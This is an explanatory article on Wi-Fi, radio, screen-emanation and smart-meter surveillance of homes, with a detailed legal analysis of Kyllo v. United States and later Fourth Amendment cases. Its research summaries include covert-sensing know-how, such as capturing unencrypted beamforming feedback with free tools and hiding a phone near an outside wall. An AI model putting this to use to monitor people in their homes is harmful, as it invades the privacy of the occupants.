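Radio can reveal typing that makes little sound, such as tapping on a phone. Moving fingers slightly alter the Wi-Fi signal around them, and a trained model can link the changes to keys. WiKI-Eve (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the reports a phone sends to a Wi-Fi router about how well the router's signal is arriving. The phone sends these reports unencrypted, so another Wi-Fi device nearby can read them without breaking into the phone or the network. Yang and colleagues (2022) had already shown that Wi-Fi methods can also use the constraints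 of language in place of training data. Okada and colleagues note that radio methods need compatible equipment and a favourable position.

An eavesdropper can recover text from a screen even if no one types it. The electrical signals that carry a picture to a display also give off weak radio waves, and a receiver synchronised with the display can use them to rebuild the picture. Wim van Eck described this method in 1985, in work that *A Survey on Acoustic Side Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2023) places among the early research on side channels. Zhuang and colleagues mention a later variation by Markus Kuhn, who recovered the picture on a cathode-ray monitor from reflected light.

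Screen text is harder to recover from digital cables than from analogue ones because digital cables encode each pixel as a pattern of bits, so the radio signal doesn't directly follow the brightness of the picture. Deep-TEMPEST (2024) used a neural network to reconstruct readable screen images from an HDMI cable's radio emissions. Such a network learns what screens usually look like, so it could presumably draw a clear but wrong letter where the signal is weak. The method can expose messages that a person receives as well as those they write. Unlike keystroke eavesdropping, it needs an antenna and a specialised radio receiver, so a court applying *Kyllo* could find that the sensor is uncommon.

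## How are presence, movement and identity recovered from Wi-Fi and electricity use?

Finding out whether anyone is at home can take less equipment than recovering the picture on a screen, which requires a specialised radio receiver. A phone or laptop can be enough, because routers, televisions, speakers and cameras in the house already emit radio waves. People change those waves by moving through them, and *Wi-Fi sensing* means inferring people's presence, movement or identity from the changes. A household's electricity use reveals less, but the utility company already records it.

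### How a body changes a radio signal

A Wi-Fi signal reaches a receiver by many paths at once. Some of it travels straight there, and the rest bounces off walls, furniture and people. In 2025, Xiao, Chen and colleagues, in *Lend Me Your Beam*, wrote the result at frequency *f* as a sum over the paths:

H(f) = Σ αₗ · e^(−j2πfτₗ)

Here αₗ is the signal strength left after path *l*, and τₗ is the time that path takes. The exponential gives each wave's phase on arrival. Waves reinforce each other when they arrive in step and partly cancel when they arrive out of step.

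Suppose a Wi-Fi signal reaches the receiver directly with strength 1, and a reflection off a person adds a wave of strength 0.2. The combined strength is 1.2 when the two waves are in step and 0.8 when they are exactly out of step. At 5 GHz a wave is about 6 cm long, so making the reflected path 3 cm longer is enough to change the total from 1.2 to 0.8. Someone crossing a room therefore makes the signal rise and fall many times a second. Breathing moves the chest by only a few millimetres and produces a faint, regular ripple. Reflections from walls and furniture stay constant, so software can subtract them.

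Wi-Fi devices measure all this so that they can correct errors in the data they receive. Each transmission opens with a preset pattern, which the receiver compares with what arrived. The result is *channel state information*, the change in strength and phase on each of the many narrow frequencies that make up a Wi-Fi channel. It is much more detailed than the signal-strength bars on a phone, but according to a survey cited in *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025), fewer than 6 per cent of devices in use let software extract it.

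A newer feature gives much of the same information away. Since Wi-Fi 5, routers with several antennas have been able to steer a signal towards a particular device, which is called beamforming. To do that, the router needs to know what the path to the device looks like. It sends out a test signal, and the device measures the channel and factors it:

H = UΣV†

The matrix V describes how the router should combine its antennas to best reach the device. The device compresses V into a list of angles and sends these back to the router unencrypted. WiKI-Eve used this *beamforming feedback* to infer typing on a phone.

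Even on a network with a password, anyone within range can record the feedback by putting an ordinary Wi-Fi card into a listening mode. The feedback is a digital description of a measurement made indoors, so an eavesdropper who receives the packet intact gets the measurement unchanged. Someone who measures the radio waves directly from the street gets a signal weakened by the wall and disturbed by passers-by, a problem that affects most side channels.

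### A phone behind the plants

Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) showed in *Et Tu Alexa?*, first circulated in 2018, how much an outsider could learn without any feedback packets. They tested one Android phone with modified firmware at 11 offices and apartments.

The eavesdropper first walks past the building for a minute or two while a phone records the strength of each device's signal. Software uses several such walks to estimate where each device sits and matches it to a room on a floor plan, which may be available from an estate agent's website. The software picked the right room 92.6 per cent of the time. The eavesdropper then hides a phone within 2 metres of the outside wall, for instance behind some plants. When a device's signal starts to fluctuate more than usual, the software infers that someone is moving near that device.

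With one Wi-Fi device per room, the system detected 80.6 per cent of the five-second periods in which a room was occupied. With four devices it detected 99.7 per cent, but about one in nine of its reports that a room was occupied was wrong, because more devices gave it more chances both to detect a person and to react to noise. It could not tell people apart or reliably distinguish them from cats and dogs. The method also does not work where thick concrete walls keep the signals in.

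Zhu and colleagues kept the same settings at every site, so the test provides some evidence of how their method performs in unfamiliar buildings. But the method relies on fluctuation, and a person reading on a sofa causes little.

### Detecting breath from 20 metres

Xiao and colleagues built LeakyBeam, which uses beamforming feedback, partly to find people who are sitting still. Breathing is easiest to see in the phase of the signal. Unfortunately, the clocks in a router and a laptop are not tightly synchronised, and this adds a random shift φ to the phase of every packet. The shift is the same for all the router's antennas, so multiplying the channel by its conjugate transpose, written †, removes it:

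(e^(−jφ)H)† (e^(−jφ)H) = H†H

The remaining signal is the difference between the antennas, which still contains the effect of the person. An eavesdropper who never sees H can approximate H†H from V and the signal strengths the device reports with it. The software then checks the signal for strong fluctuations, which suggest movement, or a steady rhythm, which suggests breathing. It needs no labelled data from the target home.

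Xiao and colleagues tested eight routers in three buildings, moving the connected device between three places in each. Volunteers walked about, kept still or left, and the software judged from 30-second recordings whether anyone was there. It detected a person in 82.7 per cent of the recordings where someone was present, compared with only 57.9 per cent when it used movement alone. It also correctly reported nobody in 96.7 per cent of the recordings where the space was empty.

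If a home is occupied 80 per cent of the time, those rates imply that a report of "someone is in" is right about 99 times in 100, and a report of "nobody is in" about six times in ten. LeakyBeam would therefore be more useful to police who want to confirm that a suspect is at home than to a burglar looking for an empty house. Watching for longer would presumably help both.

In a separate test from outside the wall, distance made little difference up to 20 metres, where the average of the two rates was still about 88 per cent. The average fell sharply at 25 metres, where the laptop stopped receiving the packets. Distance inside the home mattered more. The software detected someone sitting 4 metres from the connected device 86.7 per cent of the time, and it detected someone walking at distances of up to 7 metres.

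Xiao and colleagues also ran the older method on the same laptop. It averaged 68 per cent against the outside wall and did no better than chance at 5 metres. These results look much worse than those Zhu and colleagues reported, but the conditions were harder, because the new test included people keeping still and Zhu and colleagues had put their phone close to the building. Even so, a method that had worked in 11 buildings did badly when another team moved the receiver back a few metres.

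### Recognising a person by their walk

Beamforming feedback can also identify people, at least under some conditions. Todd and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, recorded 197 people from a student panel walking along a fixed path. Each person walked it 40 times at a normal pace, then again with a backpack, with a crate of bottles, through a turnstile and in a hurry. Four Wi-Fi devices stood in fixed positions around the path, one in the next room.

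Technical faults limited the usable feedback to 161 people. Todt and colleagues trained a standard neural network on four-fifths of the normal walks and used it to identify who had made the rest. It was right 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.6 per cent for guessing. Each walk provided about 40 feedback reports, or four seconds of data. When the network was trained on only a fifth of the walks, or eight per person, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent.

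The same kind of network scored only 82.4 per cent on channel state information, although the feedback is a compressed version of that information. Todt and colleagues had expected the feedback to give the lower score. They suggest that compression removes noise, and that the feedback describes the space in more detail even though it arrives less often. If they are right, the feedback, which anyone can intercept, is also easier to use than channel state information.

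A network can score well in such a test by learning something other than the person, such as a chair that had been moved that afternoon. Todt and colleagues therefore tested it on recordings of the empty room from just before each participant came in. It linked these to the person before or after in only 2.3 per cent of cases, so it was probably responding to the people. It could still have learned their clothes, because each visit lasted up to an hour and the training and test walks therefore came from the same day and presumably the same outfit. Participants could not wear baggy clothes, skirts, dresses or heels, which might have hidden their gait.

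The bigger limitation is that the network was tested only on people in its training data. It had to choose one of 161 names, so it would have given a passing stranger the name of a student. Todt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test it on anyone else, yet outside a laboratory most passers-by would not be in the training data.

Accuracy also depended on the position of the equipment. When the network was trained on one device and tested on another, accuracy was mostly below 5 per cent, rising to a little over 25 per cent for two antennas in the same place at different heights. Dumé (2025), in *Is your WiFi spying on you?*, reported near-perfect identification regardless of the recording angle, but this is true only for angles at which the network has trained. That condition is easier to meet with a smart speaker, which might stay on a café shelf for months, than with customers'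 phones, which move around.

Todt and colleagues describe one way an eavesdropper could get labels. On ordinary days, the eavesdropper records people's walks along with the addresses their phones broadcast, which can serve as names. If someone later leaves their phone at home to attend a protest and passes the same café, their walk may still identify them. This scenario fits the experiment fairly well because it involves a known person, a known place and fixed equipment. But it assumes that a person's walk stays recognisable in the rain, in a coat or a month later, which nobody has shown for this method.

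### New rooms, several people, few examples

Earlier work on identifying people by Wi-Fi gives reason for caution about small tests. Of the 24 earlier systems that Todt and colleagues list, only one tried to distinguish more than 50 people. They rebuilt three of the systems and tested them on their own recordings. One had a published accuracy of 88.9 per cent with six people, but managed only 69 per cent with six and did much worse with larger groups. Another fell from 88.9 to 80 per cent with 15 people. The third matched its published figure of nearly 100 per cent with 50 people and still did very well with 170. Some of the laboratory claims hold up, but it is hard to tell which from the published accuracy.

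Evidence for detecting presence is much stronger than evidence for identifying people. Two teams detected occupancy in several buildings without training on data from those buildings, whereas the Karlsruhe identification result comes from one set-up. Both tasks are harder in homes with several people. Detecting that a room is occupied does not show how many people are in it, and the Karlsruhe participants walked alone. Xiao and colleagues tracked movement from room to room in a five-room house for ten minutes, but they followed only one person, and every room had a Wi-Fi device.

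Other inferences from the same feedback are at an earlier stage. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) cites work that used the feedback to recognise gestures and locate people, and notes that most countermeasures lack formal guarantees.

### Police radar

Police have had radar designed to detect people through walls for more than a decade. It sends out radio waves, which pass through brick, wood and plaster but not metal, and compares successive reflections. The wall and furniture reflect the waves the same way each time, so the software can discard those reflections, while a person's movement or breathing changes the reflection.

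USA Today reported in January 2015 that at least 50 American law-enforcement agencies, including the FBI and the US Marshals Service, had such radars. The handheld model it described cost about $6,000 and could detect breathing from more than 50 feet away. It showed whether something was moving and how far away it was, but didn't produce a picture. The month before the report, a federal appeals court had voiced concern about one use of such a radar. The count is now old, and even then those agencies were a tiny share of the country's roughly 18,000 police agencies.

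A radar has to transmit, unlike a Wi-Fi eavesdropper, so someone with the right receiver could notice it. But it does not depend on what the occupants have plugged in.

### Motion sensing from the internet provider

Many more households now own equipment that can detect movement by Wi-Fi. In August 2026, TechSpot reported that the American internet provider Comcast had begun rolling out WiFi Motion, a free feature for its newer routers. It monitors the signals between the router and other devices in the home and alerts the customer's phone when those signals change. The figure in the title of The Next Web's *Comcast is turning tens of millions of routers into motion detectors* is the number of capable routers. The feature is off by default, so probably far fewer homes use it. In Canada, Rogers offers a similar service, also off by default, and tells customers that it is not a home security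 service.

Comcast promises less than the researchers report. Its terms say the feature works only where signals between the router and other devices are strong, and do not guarantee performance. The company also says the feature cannot identify specific people. According to Circuit Magazine, it may confuse a small pet with a child of similar size, and a neighbour's movements can set it off in buildings with shared walls. A householder who turns it on may therefore collect some information about the flat next door.

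Comcast says the app also shows seven days of past motion events. An officer with a radar learns whether someone is moving now, but a week of events could show when a household sleeps and leaves for work. Comcast states on its support page that it may disclose information from WiFi Motion to third parties "without further notice to you" in connection with a police investigation. The security writer Bruce Schneier highlighted this clause in *Wireless Routers as Motion Detectors* (2026). SlashGear's *Millions Of Comcast Routers Are Now Wi-Fi Powered Motion Detectors* quotes a narrower statement, that the company may have to disclose the information in response to a valid subpoena, court order or search warrant. Under either statement, police might get the record from Comcast without sensing anything themselves, which brings in the third-party doctrine.

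### Free tools and a common standard

Someone who wants to listen from outside can get much of the software free. Xiao and colleagues captured the feedback on a laptop with its normal antennas, using Wireshark, an open-source program that network engineers use for routine fault-finding. Zhu and colleagues adapted Nexmon, a free set of firmware modifications for some Wi-Fi chips. These tools only collect the signals. Working out who is at home still takes analysis software of the kind the research teams wrote, although the Karlsruhe network was deliberately simple and required no specialist knowledge of radio.

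Sensing became an official part of Wi-Fi on 26 September 2025, when IEEE 802.11, the working group that writes the standards, published an amendment called 802.11bf. Until then, sensing software had to reuse measurements meant for communication. The amendment gives devices a procedure for taking measurements specifically for sensing. *IEEE 802.11bf* (Ropitault, Blandino and colleagues, 2023) describes the first draft, in which the transmitter and receiver can be separate devices and several can take part at once. The amendment covers frequencies between 1 and 7.125 GHz and above 45 GHz, which include the bands that home routers use.

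The standard will probably make sensing more reliable and easier to sell, but publication alone does not put it into routers, and LeakyBeam and the Karlsruhe method both work without it. Todt and colleagues had urged the standard's developers to add effective privacy protection or abandon beamforming. On 23 October 2026 the working group published a separate privacy amendment, 802.11bi, which grew out of concern about personal information such as location and movements. Todt told Dumé that even a better standard would have a limited effect, because millions of vulnerable devices are already in use.

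### What an electricity meter reveals

An electricity meter measures a household's total consumption, and software can partly work out which appliances contributed to it. At any moment the total is roughly

P(t) = Σ sᵢ(t) · pᵢ + e(t)

where pᵢ is the power that appliance *i* draws, sᵢ(t) is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, and e(t) is everything the model leaves out. The engineer George Hart set out the basic method in a 1992 paper. Software looks for sudden steps in the total and pairs each rise with a later fall of the same size. A rise of 2,000 watts followed three minutes later by an equal fall is probably a kettle. A fridge draws far less and switches on and off around the clock, whether anyone is home or not.

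Appliances that use similar amounts of electricity are hard to tell apart, and some, such as washing machines, use different amounts as they run. Newer systems use neural networks trained on homes with a separate meter on each appliance. These networks learn the pattern of electricity use over a whole washing cycle, but like the keyboard models, they are hard to apply beyond their training data, because other homes have different appliances.

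How much household activity can be recovered from electricity data depends on how often the meter takes a reading. With a reading every second, a kettle boiling for three minutes appears as a sharp block 2,000 watts high. Over a 15-minute interval, the same kettle raises the average by 400 watts, an increase that many other appliances could cause. Over an hour, it raises the average by 100 watts, the same as an old-fashioned light bulb left on throughout. Many American utilities record at intervals of 15 minutes to an hour, and a federal appeals court considered 15-minute readings in a 2018 case about a city's smart meters.

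It is easier to infer from electricity use whether someone is home than which appliances are running. Kleiminger, Beckel and Santini reported in 2015 that they could tell with 83 to 94 per cent accuracy whether Swiss homes were occupied, using meter readings taken every second. These figures need to be compared with how often the homes were occupied. In a home that is occupied 80 per cent of the time, a program that always predicted "occupied" would be 80 per cent accurate without any meter data.

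Coarse electricity readings can still show routines, because the utility has months of them. Hourly readings from fifty Tuesdays can show when the household usually gets up, even though a single reading reveals little about one morning. A week in August when only the fridge runs suggests that everyone has gone away.

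## What did Kyllo v. United States decide?

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that federal agents had conducted a search when they pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home from the street to detect heat escaping through the walls. The evidence against Kyllo also included his electricity bills, which can reveal household activity too, but the case concerned the heat rather than the bills.

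### A scan at 3.20 in the morning

In 1991 William Elliott, an agent of the US Department of the Interior, began to suspect that Kyllo was growing marijuana in his home, one of three joined units in Florence, Oregon. Growing marijuana indoors usually takes high-intensity lamps. The lamps produce more heat than the plants can stand, so growers typically vent the heat outside (Childers 2003, *Kyllo v. United States*).

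At 3.20 a.m. on 16 January 1992, Elliott and another officer scanned the building with an Agema Thermovision 210, first from a car across the street and then from the street behind. The scan took a few minutes. A thermal imager works like a video camera that records infrared radiation. Almost everything emits this radiation, and emits more of it as it gets hotter. The imager sends out no beam. On its screen, cool surfaces look black and hot ones white.

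On the thermal imager, one side wall of Kyllo's home and the roof over his garage looked hotter than the rest of the home and much warmer than the neighbours' homes. The imager showed no people, rooms or lamps. In a report that Kyllo submitted, an expert questioned even this crude picture, because turning up the camera's gain and contrast made the walls and roof look hotter than they were.

A magistrate judge issued a warrant based on the scan, informants' tips and the utility bills, and agents found more than 100 plants. Kyllo asked the trial court to exclude the evidence. When it refused, he pleaded guilty on terms that let him appeal. The federal appeals court ruled that he failed both parts of the *Katz* test because he had not tried to hide the heat and the imager had exposed nothing intimate. Four other federal appeals courts had also allowed such scans without a warrant. A fifth had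 disagreed, but later withdrew that ruling and decided the case on other grounds.

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the opinion reversing the decision, joined by Justices Souter, Thomas, Ginsburg and Breyer. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justices O'Connor and Kennedy. Both groups included conservatives and liberals. The ruling did not settle Kyllo's case, because the trial court still had to decide whether the tips and utility bills would have justified the warrant without the scan. Childers notes that investigators of indoor growers typically have such evidence, so in practice the ruling may only require them to get a warrant before scanning.

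### The four parts of the rule

Under Scalia's rule, police conduct a search when they use "sense-enhancing technology" to obtain "any information regarding the interior of the home" that they could not otherwise have obtained without physically entering a protected area. The rule applies "at least where (as here)" the technology "is not in general public use". Such a search is presumptively unconstitutional without a warrant.

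Because the rule applies only to sense-enhancing technology, officers on a pavement may still look at a house as any passer-by would. Scalia did not define the term, and Stevens thought it far too broad. Stevens noted that the Court had held in 1983 that a trained dog's sniff for drugs was not a search, but that the new rule would cover a machine doing the same job outside a house.

The information also has to concern the inside of a home. Scalia conceded that the *Katz* test might be hard to refine for telephone booths, cars and even the uncovered parts of a home's grounds, but he thought there was a "ready criterion" for the interior, a minimum of privacy with deep roots in the common law. His rule therefore gives little protection to someone typing in a café or walking past its smart speaker, who would have to rely on *Katz*. Stevens objected to this limit too, arguing that a device that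 gave police the equivalent of access to an office or a telephone booth would be just as intrusive.

Stevens argued that anyone might notice a warm house, for example because snow melted faster on part of its roof. Scalia replied that no outside observer could have judged the relative heat of Kyllo's home that night without the imager. He also wrote that having a lawful way to learn something does not excuse using an unlawful one. Police might find out how many people are in a house by watching it all year, but they may not break in to count them. The same reasoning would apply to radar or Wi-Fi sensing. A neighbour might be able to tell from the lights and the car that someone is at home, but that would not by itself entitle police to find out with a device that detects the occupant's breathing.

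### Why the warmth of a roof counts as private

As a fallback, the government argued that the scan had revealed no private activity. Scalia answered that in the home "all details are intimate details". The Court had never made the home's protection depend on the quality or quantity of what police learned. An officer who opens the front door a crack and sees only the hall rug has still searched the home. In earlier cases, the Court had found a search where a tracking beeper revealed only that a can of ether was in a house, and where an officer moved a turntable to read its serial number.

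Justice Scalia also thought a rule protecting only intimate details would be unworkable. A crude imager might reveal when "the lady of the house" takes her nightly sauna, while a more advanced one might detect only that someone had left a closet light on. Courts would have to decide which household activities are intimate, and even then an officer could not know before switching on a device whether it would reveal any of them.

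This part of the reasoning especially helps people whose homes give off signals that reveal little. LeakyBeam, which detects occupants from Wi-Fi feedback, reports only whether someone is there. Under Scalia's rule, even that counts as information about the interior of a home, though a test of intimacy might treat it as too minor to matter.

### A rule for better machines

The government's main argument was that the imager had measured only heat from the outside of the house. Scalia replied that *Katz* had already rejected this reasoning, since the microphone on the telephone booth had also picked up only sound waves that reached the outside. A powerful directional microphone likewise picks up only sound that has left a house, and a satellite camera picks up only light that has left it. If collecting only what leaves a house were enough to avoid the Fourth Amendment, he wrote, homeowners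 would be "at the mercy of advancing technology", including devices that could detect everything people did indoors.

He accepted that the Agema was "relatively crude", but said the rule had to account for more sophisticated systems already in use or in development. A footnote lists several from a Justice Department programme's website, including a handheld ultrasound device for use through walls and a "Radar Flashlight" for detecting people behind them. Police were using such radars by 2015.

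Childers objects that the Court had previously refused to treat a potential invasion of privacy as a search. He thinks it should have decided the case on what this imager did, and that the record was enough to do so. The imager's operator had testified to concluding that something unusual inside the building was generating excess heat, which is information about the interior. A ruling on that basis would have reached the same result but given police much less guidance about later devices.

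### Where "general public use" came from

The qualification about public use comes from three cases in which officials looked down from aircraft. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police in Santa Clara had a tip that marijuana was growing in a back garden, but fences up to 10 feet high blocked their view. They hired a private plane, flew over at 1,000 feet and recognised the plants with the naked eye. The U.S. Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that this was not a search. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that "private and commercial flight in the public airways is routine", so the owner could not reasonably expect the garden to go unseen from above.

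Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting in California v. Ciraolo, thought ordinary air passengers posed a trivial risk to privacy because at most they glimpse gardens briefly, without knowing whose they are. He observed that many people put up fences but few build roofs over their gardens.

On the same day, the Court decided *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States*, which was about equipment as well as flight. Dow had refused the Environmental Protection Agency a second inspection of a 2,000-acre chemical plant in Michigan, so the agency hired a commercial photographer to take pictures from the air. The Court again found no search. Burger wrote that anyone with an airplane and an aerial camera could readily take the same photographs. He added that surveillance with highly sophisticated equipment "not generally available to the public", such as satellites, might require a warrant. That wording is the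 closest precedent for the phrase in *Kyllo*.

The mapping camera had cost more than $22,000, and Powell doubted that members of the public would buy one. He also warned that if the sophistication of the equipment became the test, privacy would be seriously at risk as new technology spread through society.

The last of the three, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Riley* (1989), concerned a greenhouse with about a tenth of its roof missing. A sheriff's officer circled it in a helicopter at 400 feet and saw marijuana through the gaps. Four justices concluded that this was not a search because any member of the public could lawfully have flown there, and because helicopter flight was routine. They cited more than 10,000 registered helicopters and nearly 32,000 pilots.

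Justice Sandra Day O'Connor cast the fifth vote but rejected the emphasis on air-safety rules. She asked whether members of the public flew at that height often enough to make the owner's expectation of privacy unreasonable. The four dissenters also considered how common such flights were. Five justices therefore agreed that whether the public actually flew at that height mattered more than whether the law allowed it, though they disagreed about how often the public did so.

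In *Ciraolo* and in O'Connor's opinion, the result depends on how often ordinary people are in a position to see, while in *Dow* it depends on whether they could obtain the equipment. The phrase "general public use" does not specify which of these matters. They can lead to different results, since a device may be in millions of homes although hardly anyone points it at the neighbours.

### Stevens's dissent

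Stevens would have separated "through-the-wall" surveillance, which gives direct access to a private area, from "off-the-wall" observation of what has already left it. He wrote that heat enters the public domain when it leaves a building, as kitchen smells do. He argued that officials should be free to monitor escaping smoke, gases or radioactivity that might endanger the community, and that a homeowner who wants to conceal unusual heat can add insulation.

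In dissent, Justice Stevens would have required a warrant only where technology gives its user "the functional equivalent of actual presence." He accepted *Katz* because the microphone had captured the words spoken in the booth, but he would also have accepted a device that registered only the volume of the conversation. By this standard, using radar through a window to recover a conversation from a crisp packet would presumably be a search, even though the radar measures a vibration. It is less clear whether detecting that someone is at home amounts to presence.

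Scalia thought the distinction between off-the-wall and through-the-wall surveillance did not hold in practice, because even the most advanced thermal imagers measure heat off the wall, yet Stevens disapproved of any that could show activity indoors. Wi-Fi sensing can also be intrusive while passive, since an eavesdropper can detect breathing without transmitting anything. The justices also disagreed about whether drawing an inference can itself be a search.

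The dissent was stronger on public use. Stevens pointed out that the majority didn't say how much use was enough and assumed that thermal imagers fell short. According to the trial record, manufacturers had made close to 1,000 units of the model used in the case, 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor and 5,000 to 6,000 of a competing product. Anyone could rent one from "half a dozen national companies" by calling a toll-free number. Stevens suggested, perhaps not entirely seriously, that the Court order a hearing on whether this amounted to general public use.

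Stevens's larger objection was that the criterion is "somewhat perverse". The threat to privacy will probably grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get, but the majority's wording appears to end protection at that point. Stevens had joined the majority in both *Ciraolo* and *Dow*, which helped to build the line of cases behind the criterion. Those votes make his position less consistent, but they do not answer his objection.

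Scalia did not really answer it either. In a footnote, he wrote that Stevens's quarrel was with the Court's precedents and quoted the passage from *Ciraolo* about routine flight. Since thermal imaging was clearly not "routine", he added, "we decline in this case to reexamine that factor".

### What the opinion left undefined

Scalia did not say whose use counts toward "general public use." The figures in the record covered equipment available for commercial, personal and police purposes. In *Riley*, Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that police flights could not help to show public use of the airspace, and O'Connor treated them as inconclusive. Excluding police use of devices in the same way would stop police from making a technology "public" simply by buying a lot of it, but *Kyllo* does not settle whether courts should do so.

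The Court also set no numerical threshold for "general public use." The imagers in Stevens's footnote total between 10,000 and 12,000, about the same as the number of helicopters that four justices, including Scalia, had cited in *Riley* as evidence that helicopter flight was routine. The counts are not strictly comparable, because one helicopter can pass over thousands of homes, but the number of machines alone cannot explain why helicopter flight was considered routine and thermal imaging was not.

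The opinion also does not specify how broadly to define the technology. A court could count one model, all thermal imagers or, with newer systems, the sensor and its software separately. Nor does the opinion specify the date at which to judge how common a device is, although nine years passed between the scan and the decision. It also does not specify who has to prove how common the device is. In *Riley*, O'Connor had put that burden on the defendant, while the dissenters would have put it on the government.

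The most important uncertainty is whether public use is part of the rule at all. In *Kyllo v. United States and the Partial Ascendance of Justice Scalia's Fourth Amendment* (2001), the law professor Richard Seamon argues that the majority mentioned public use only because precedent forced it to. The footnote says only that public use "may be a factor". Scalia also said that his rule would preserve the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. Seamon thinks Scalia cannot have meant that guarantee to expire once imagers became common. Childers reads the public-use language as an actual limit on the rule, so he calls the decision a "temporary reprieve".

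The wording partly supports Seamon. "At least where" introduces a condition under which the rule certainly applies and leaves open what happens otherwise. When Scalia restated the holding at the end of the opinion, he included among its conditions that the device is not in general public use, but again did not say that using a common device is never a search. The aerial cases give limited support for that conclusion, because they concerned gardens, a factory and a greenhouse partly open to the sky. In *Dow*, Burger expressly set aside devices that penetrate walls to record conversations, which he said would raise "far more serious questions". But a homeowner facing a common device could not rely on *Kyllo*'s stated holding alone, and would have to persuade a court that a device's common use should matter less inside a house than it did above a garden.

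## When is a sensing technique in general public use?

Lower courts have spent more than twenty years working out what *Kyllo* meant by general public use, with little help from the Supreme Court. In the leading cases, some judges looked at how many people own a device and others at what people ordinarily do with it, but none set a threshold or asked for sales figures. In the case closest to Wi-Fi sensing, which involved a radar that detects breathing inside a house, the judges did not decide whether the device was in general public use.

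### A radar in Wichita

Steven Denson served a prison term for armed robbery and later stopped reporting to his probation officer. Officers found his name on the utility account of a house in Wichita, Kansas, and went there with an arrest warrant at about 8.30 one morning. They scanned the house from outside with a handheld radar, which indicated that someone was inside. They entered and found Denson and several guns, which he could not legally possess as a convicted felon. He argued that scanning the house without a search warrant had tainted the entry and the evidence.

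The federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, which covers Kansas and five other states, ruled against Denson in December 2014. Judge Neil Gorsuch, who now sits on the Supreme Court, wrote that using "such a powerful tool to search inside homes" raised "grave Fourth Amendment questions", but he did not resolve them. According to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Denson*, even without the radar, officers had enough reason to think Denson was home. He was the main account holder, he had no job and no other known address, and the electricity meter was running unusually fast. The meter's speed was also an incidental signal, though a cruder one, and it helped the court avoid ruling on the radar.

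Denson also argued that the radar reading undercut the officers' reason for the search that uncovered the guns. They were checking the house for other people who might attack them, but the radar had suggested that only one person was inside. Techdirt's *Judge Tackles Police Use Of Radar To Scan Home Interiors* quotes Gorsuch taking this point seriously, but the court upheld the search because there was too little evidence that the reading had ruled out the danger.

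Techdirt's writer thought the scan looked like a search under *Kyllo*, and that seems right by any measure of general public use, since the radar was expensive and its reported buyers were law-enforcement agencies. Operators also hold this kind of radar against the wall, like a stud finder, so a court might treat its use as a physical intrusion. If it did, it would not matter how common the device became.

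### Electricity meters in Naperville

The city of Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electricity utility. With help from an $11 million federal grant, it began replacing meters that gave one monthly total with smart meters that record consumption every 15 minutes, and it kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but that meter recorded the same data, and a group of residents sued.

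The Seventh Circuit held in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) that collecting smart-meter readings was a search. The thermal imager in *Kyllo* had shown only that something in the house was giving off a lot of heat, whereas the residents alleged that the meters could show when they slept, ate and went out, and which appliances they owned. The court had to accept those allegations as true at that stage, so nobody had to prove how well such inferences work with readings taken every 15 minutes.

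The city could have avoided this result if smart meters had been in general public use. The judges acknowledged that the "exact contours of this qualifier are unclear", but they read *Kyllo* as suggesting that a technology qualifies when it is "both widely available and routinely used by the general public". Smart meters did not qualify because only part of "a highly specialized industry" had adopted them.

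That reasoning relies on a count of utilities. According to government figures, more than half of American electricity meters were smart in 2018, and about seven in ten were by 2022, so a court that counted homes might have decided the other way. If it had counted people who use a smart meter to learn about someone else's household, it would have found almost none. *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* (Kerr, 2018) describes the ruling as making the collection a search at least until the meters come into general public use. If homes are the right measure, the meters may already be in general public use, although their readings reveal as much as before.

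The residents lost anyway, because the judges found the search reasonable. Utility staff, not police, collected the data, and the city had promised not to give it to police without a warrant or court order. The meters also helped the utility cut costs and restore power faster. But the judges warned that shorter intervals or easier police access might change their minds. They could set those limits only because the collection was a search. If smart meters came into general public use, the Fourth Amendment might no longer stop a city from dropping its promise or reading the meters every second.

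### Cameras on a pole

Three years later, the same court found that cameras were in general public use. Police investigating a methamphetamine ring in central Illinois had fixed three cameras to utility poles near Travis Tuggle's house without seeking a warrant. The cameras recorded day and night for about 18 months. Officers could zoom, pan and tilt them remotely, and they counted more than 100 suspected drug deliveries.

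In the Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Travis Tuggle* (2021), the judges first considered the use of a camera apart from how long it ran. They held that cameras were in general public use because virtually all Americans carry one and many have one on the doorbell. They cited no figures, and hardly needed any once they had defined the technology as "cameras". But while most Americans own a phone and some have a doorbell camera, hardly any keep a remotely controlled camera trained on someone else's front door for a year and a half.

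The judges then asked whether 18 months of recording changed anything, and held that it did not. Dorf on Law's *Telephone Pole Cameras and Long-Term Government Surveillance* (2021) called this two-step analysis "odd" because it started from a one-second picture of a home. The judges were uneasy too, and opened their opinion by warning that the law as it stands may give the government "ever-wider latitude" as technologies spread.

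The privacy group EPIC and several allies asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that pole cameras, and the software that analyses their footage, had become far more capable (EPIC, 2021). The Court declined. In *United States of America v. Charles House* (2024), the Seventh Circuit stood by its earlier decision. According to Bloomberg Law's *7th Cir. Affirms Cops’ Warrantless Use of Surveillance Cameras* (2024), the court reasoned that police had seen no more than "any observer on the sidewalk" could.

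That reasoning limits how far these cases apply to sensing through walls. Tuggle had put up no fence, and the cameras showed only the outside of his house. The judges relied on how common cameras are, but also on the officers' lawful position and on what passers-by could see. No passer-by can see someone breathing behind a wall, so a prosecutor defending Wi-Fi sensing would have to rely solely on how common the technology is.

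### A zoom lens over Alaska

In 2012 two Alaska state troopers flew past a wooded property near Fairbanks where an informant had reported marijuana plants. They photographed John McKelvey's translucent greenhouse from about 600 feet up and at least a quarter of a mile away, using a lens that magnified it about nine times. The pictures showed buckets holding plants that nobody could identify. The troopers obtained a warrant based on the pictures and the tip.

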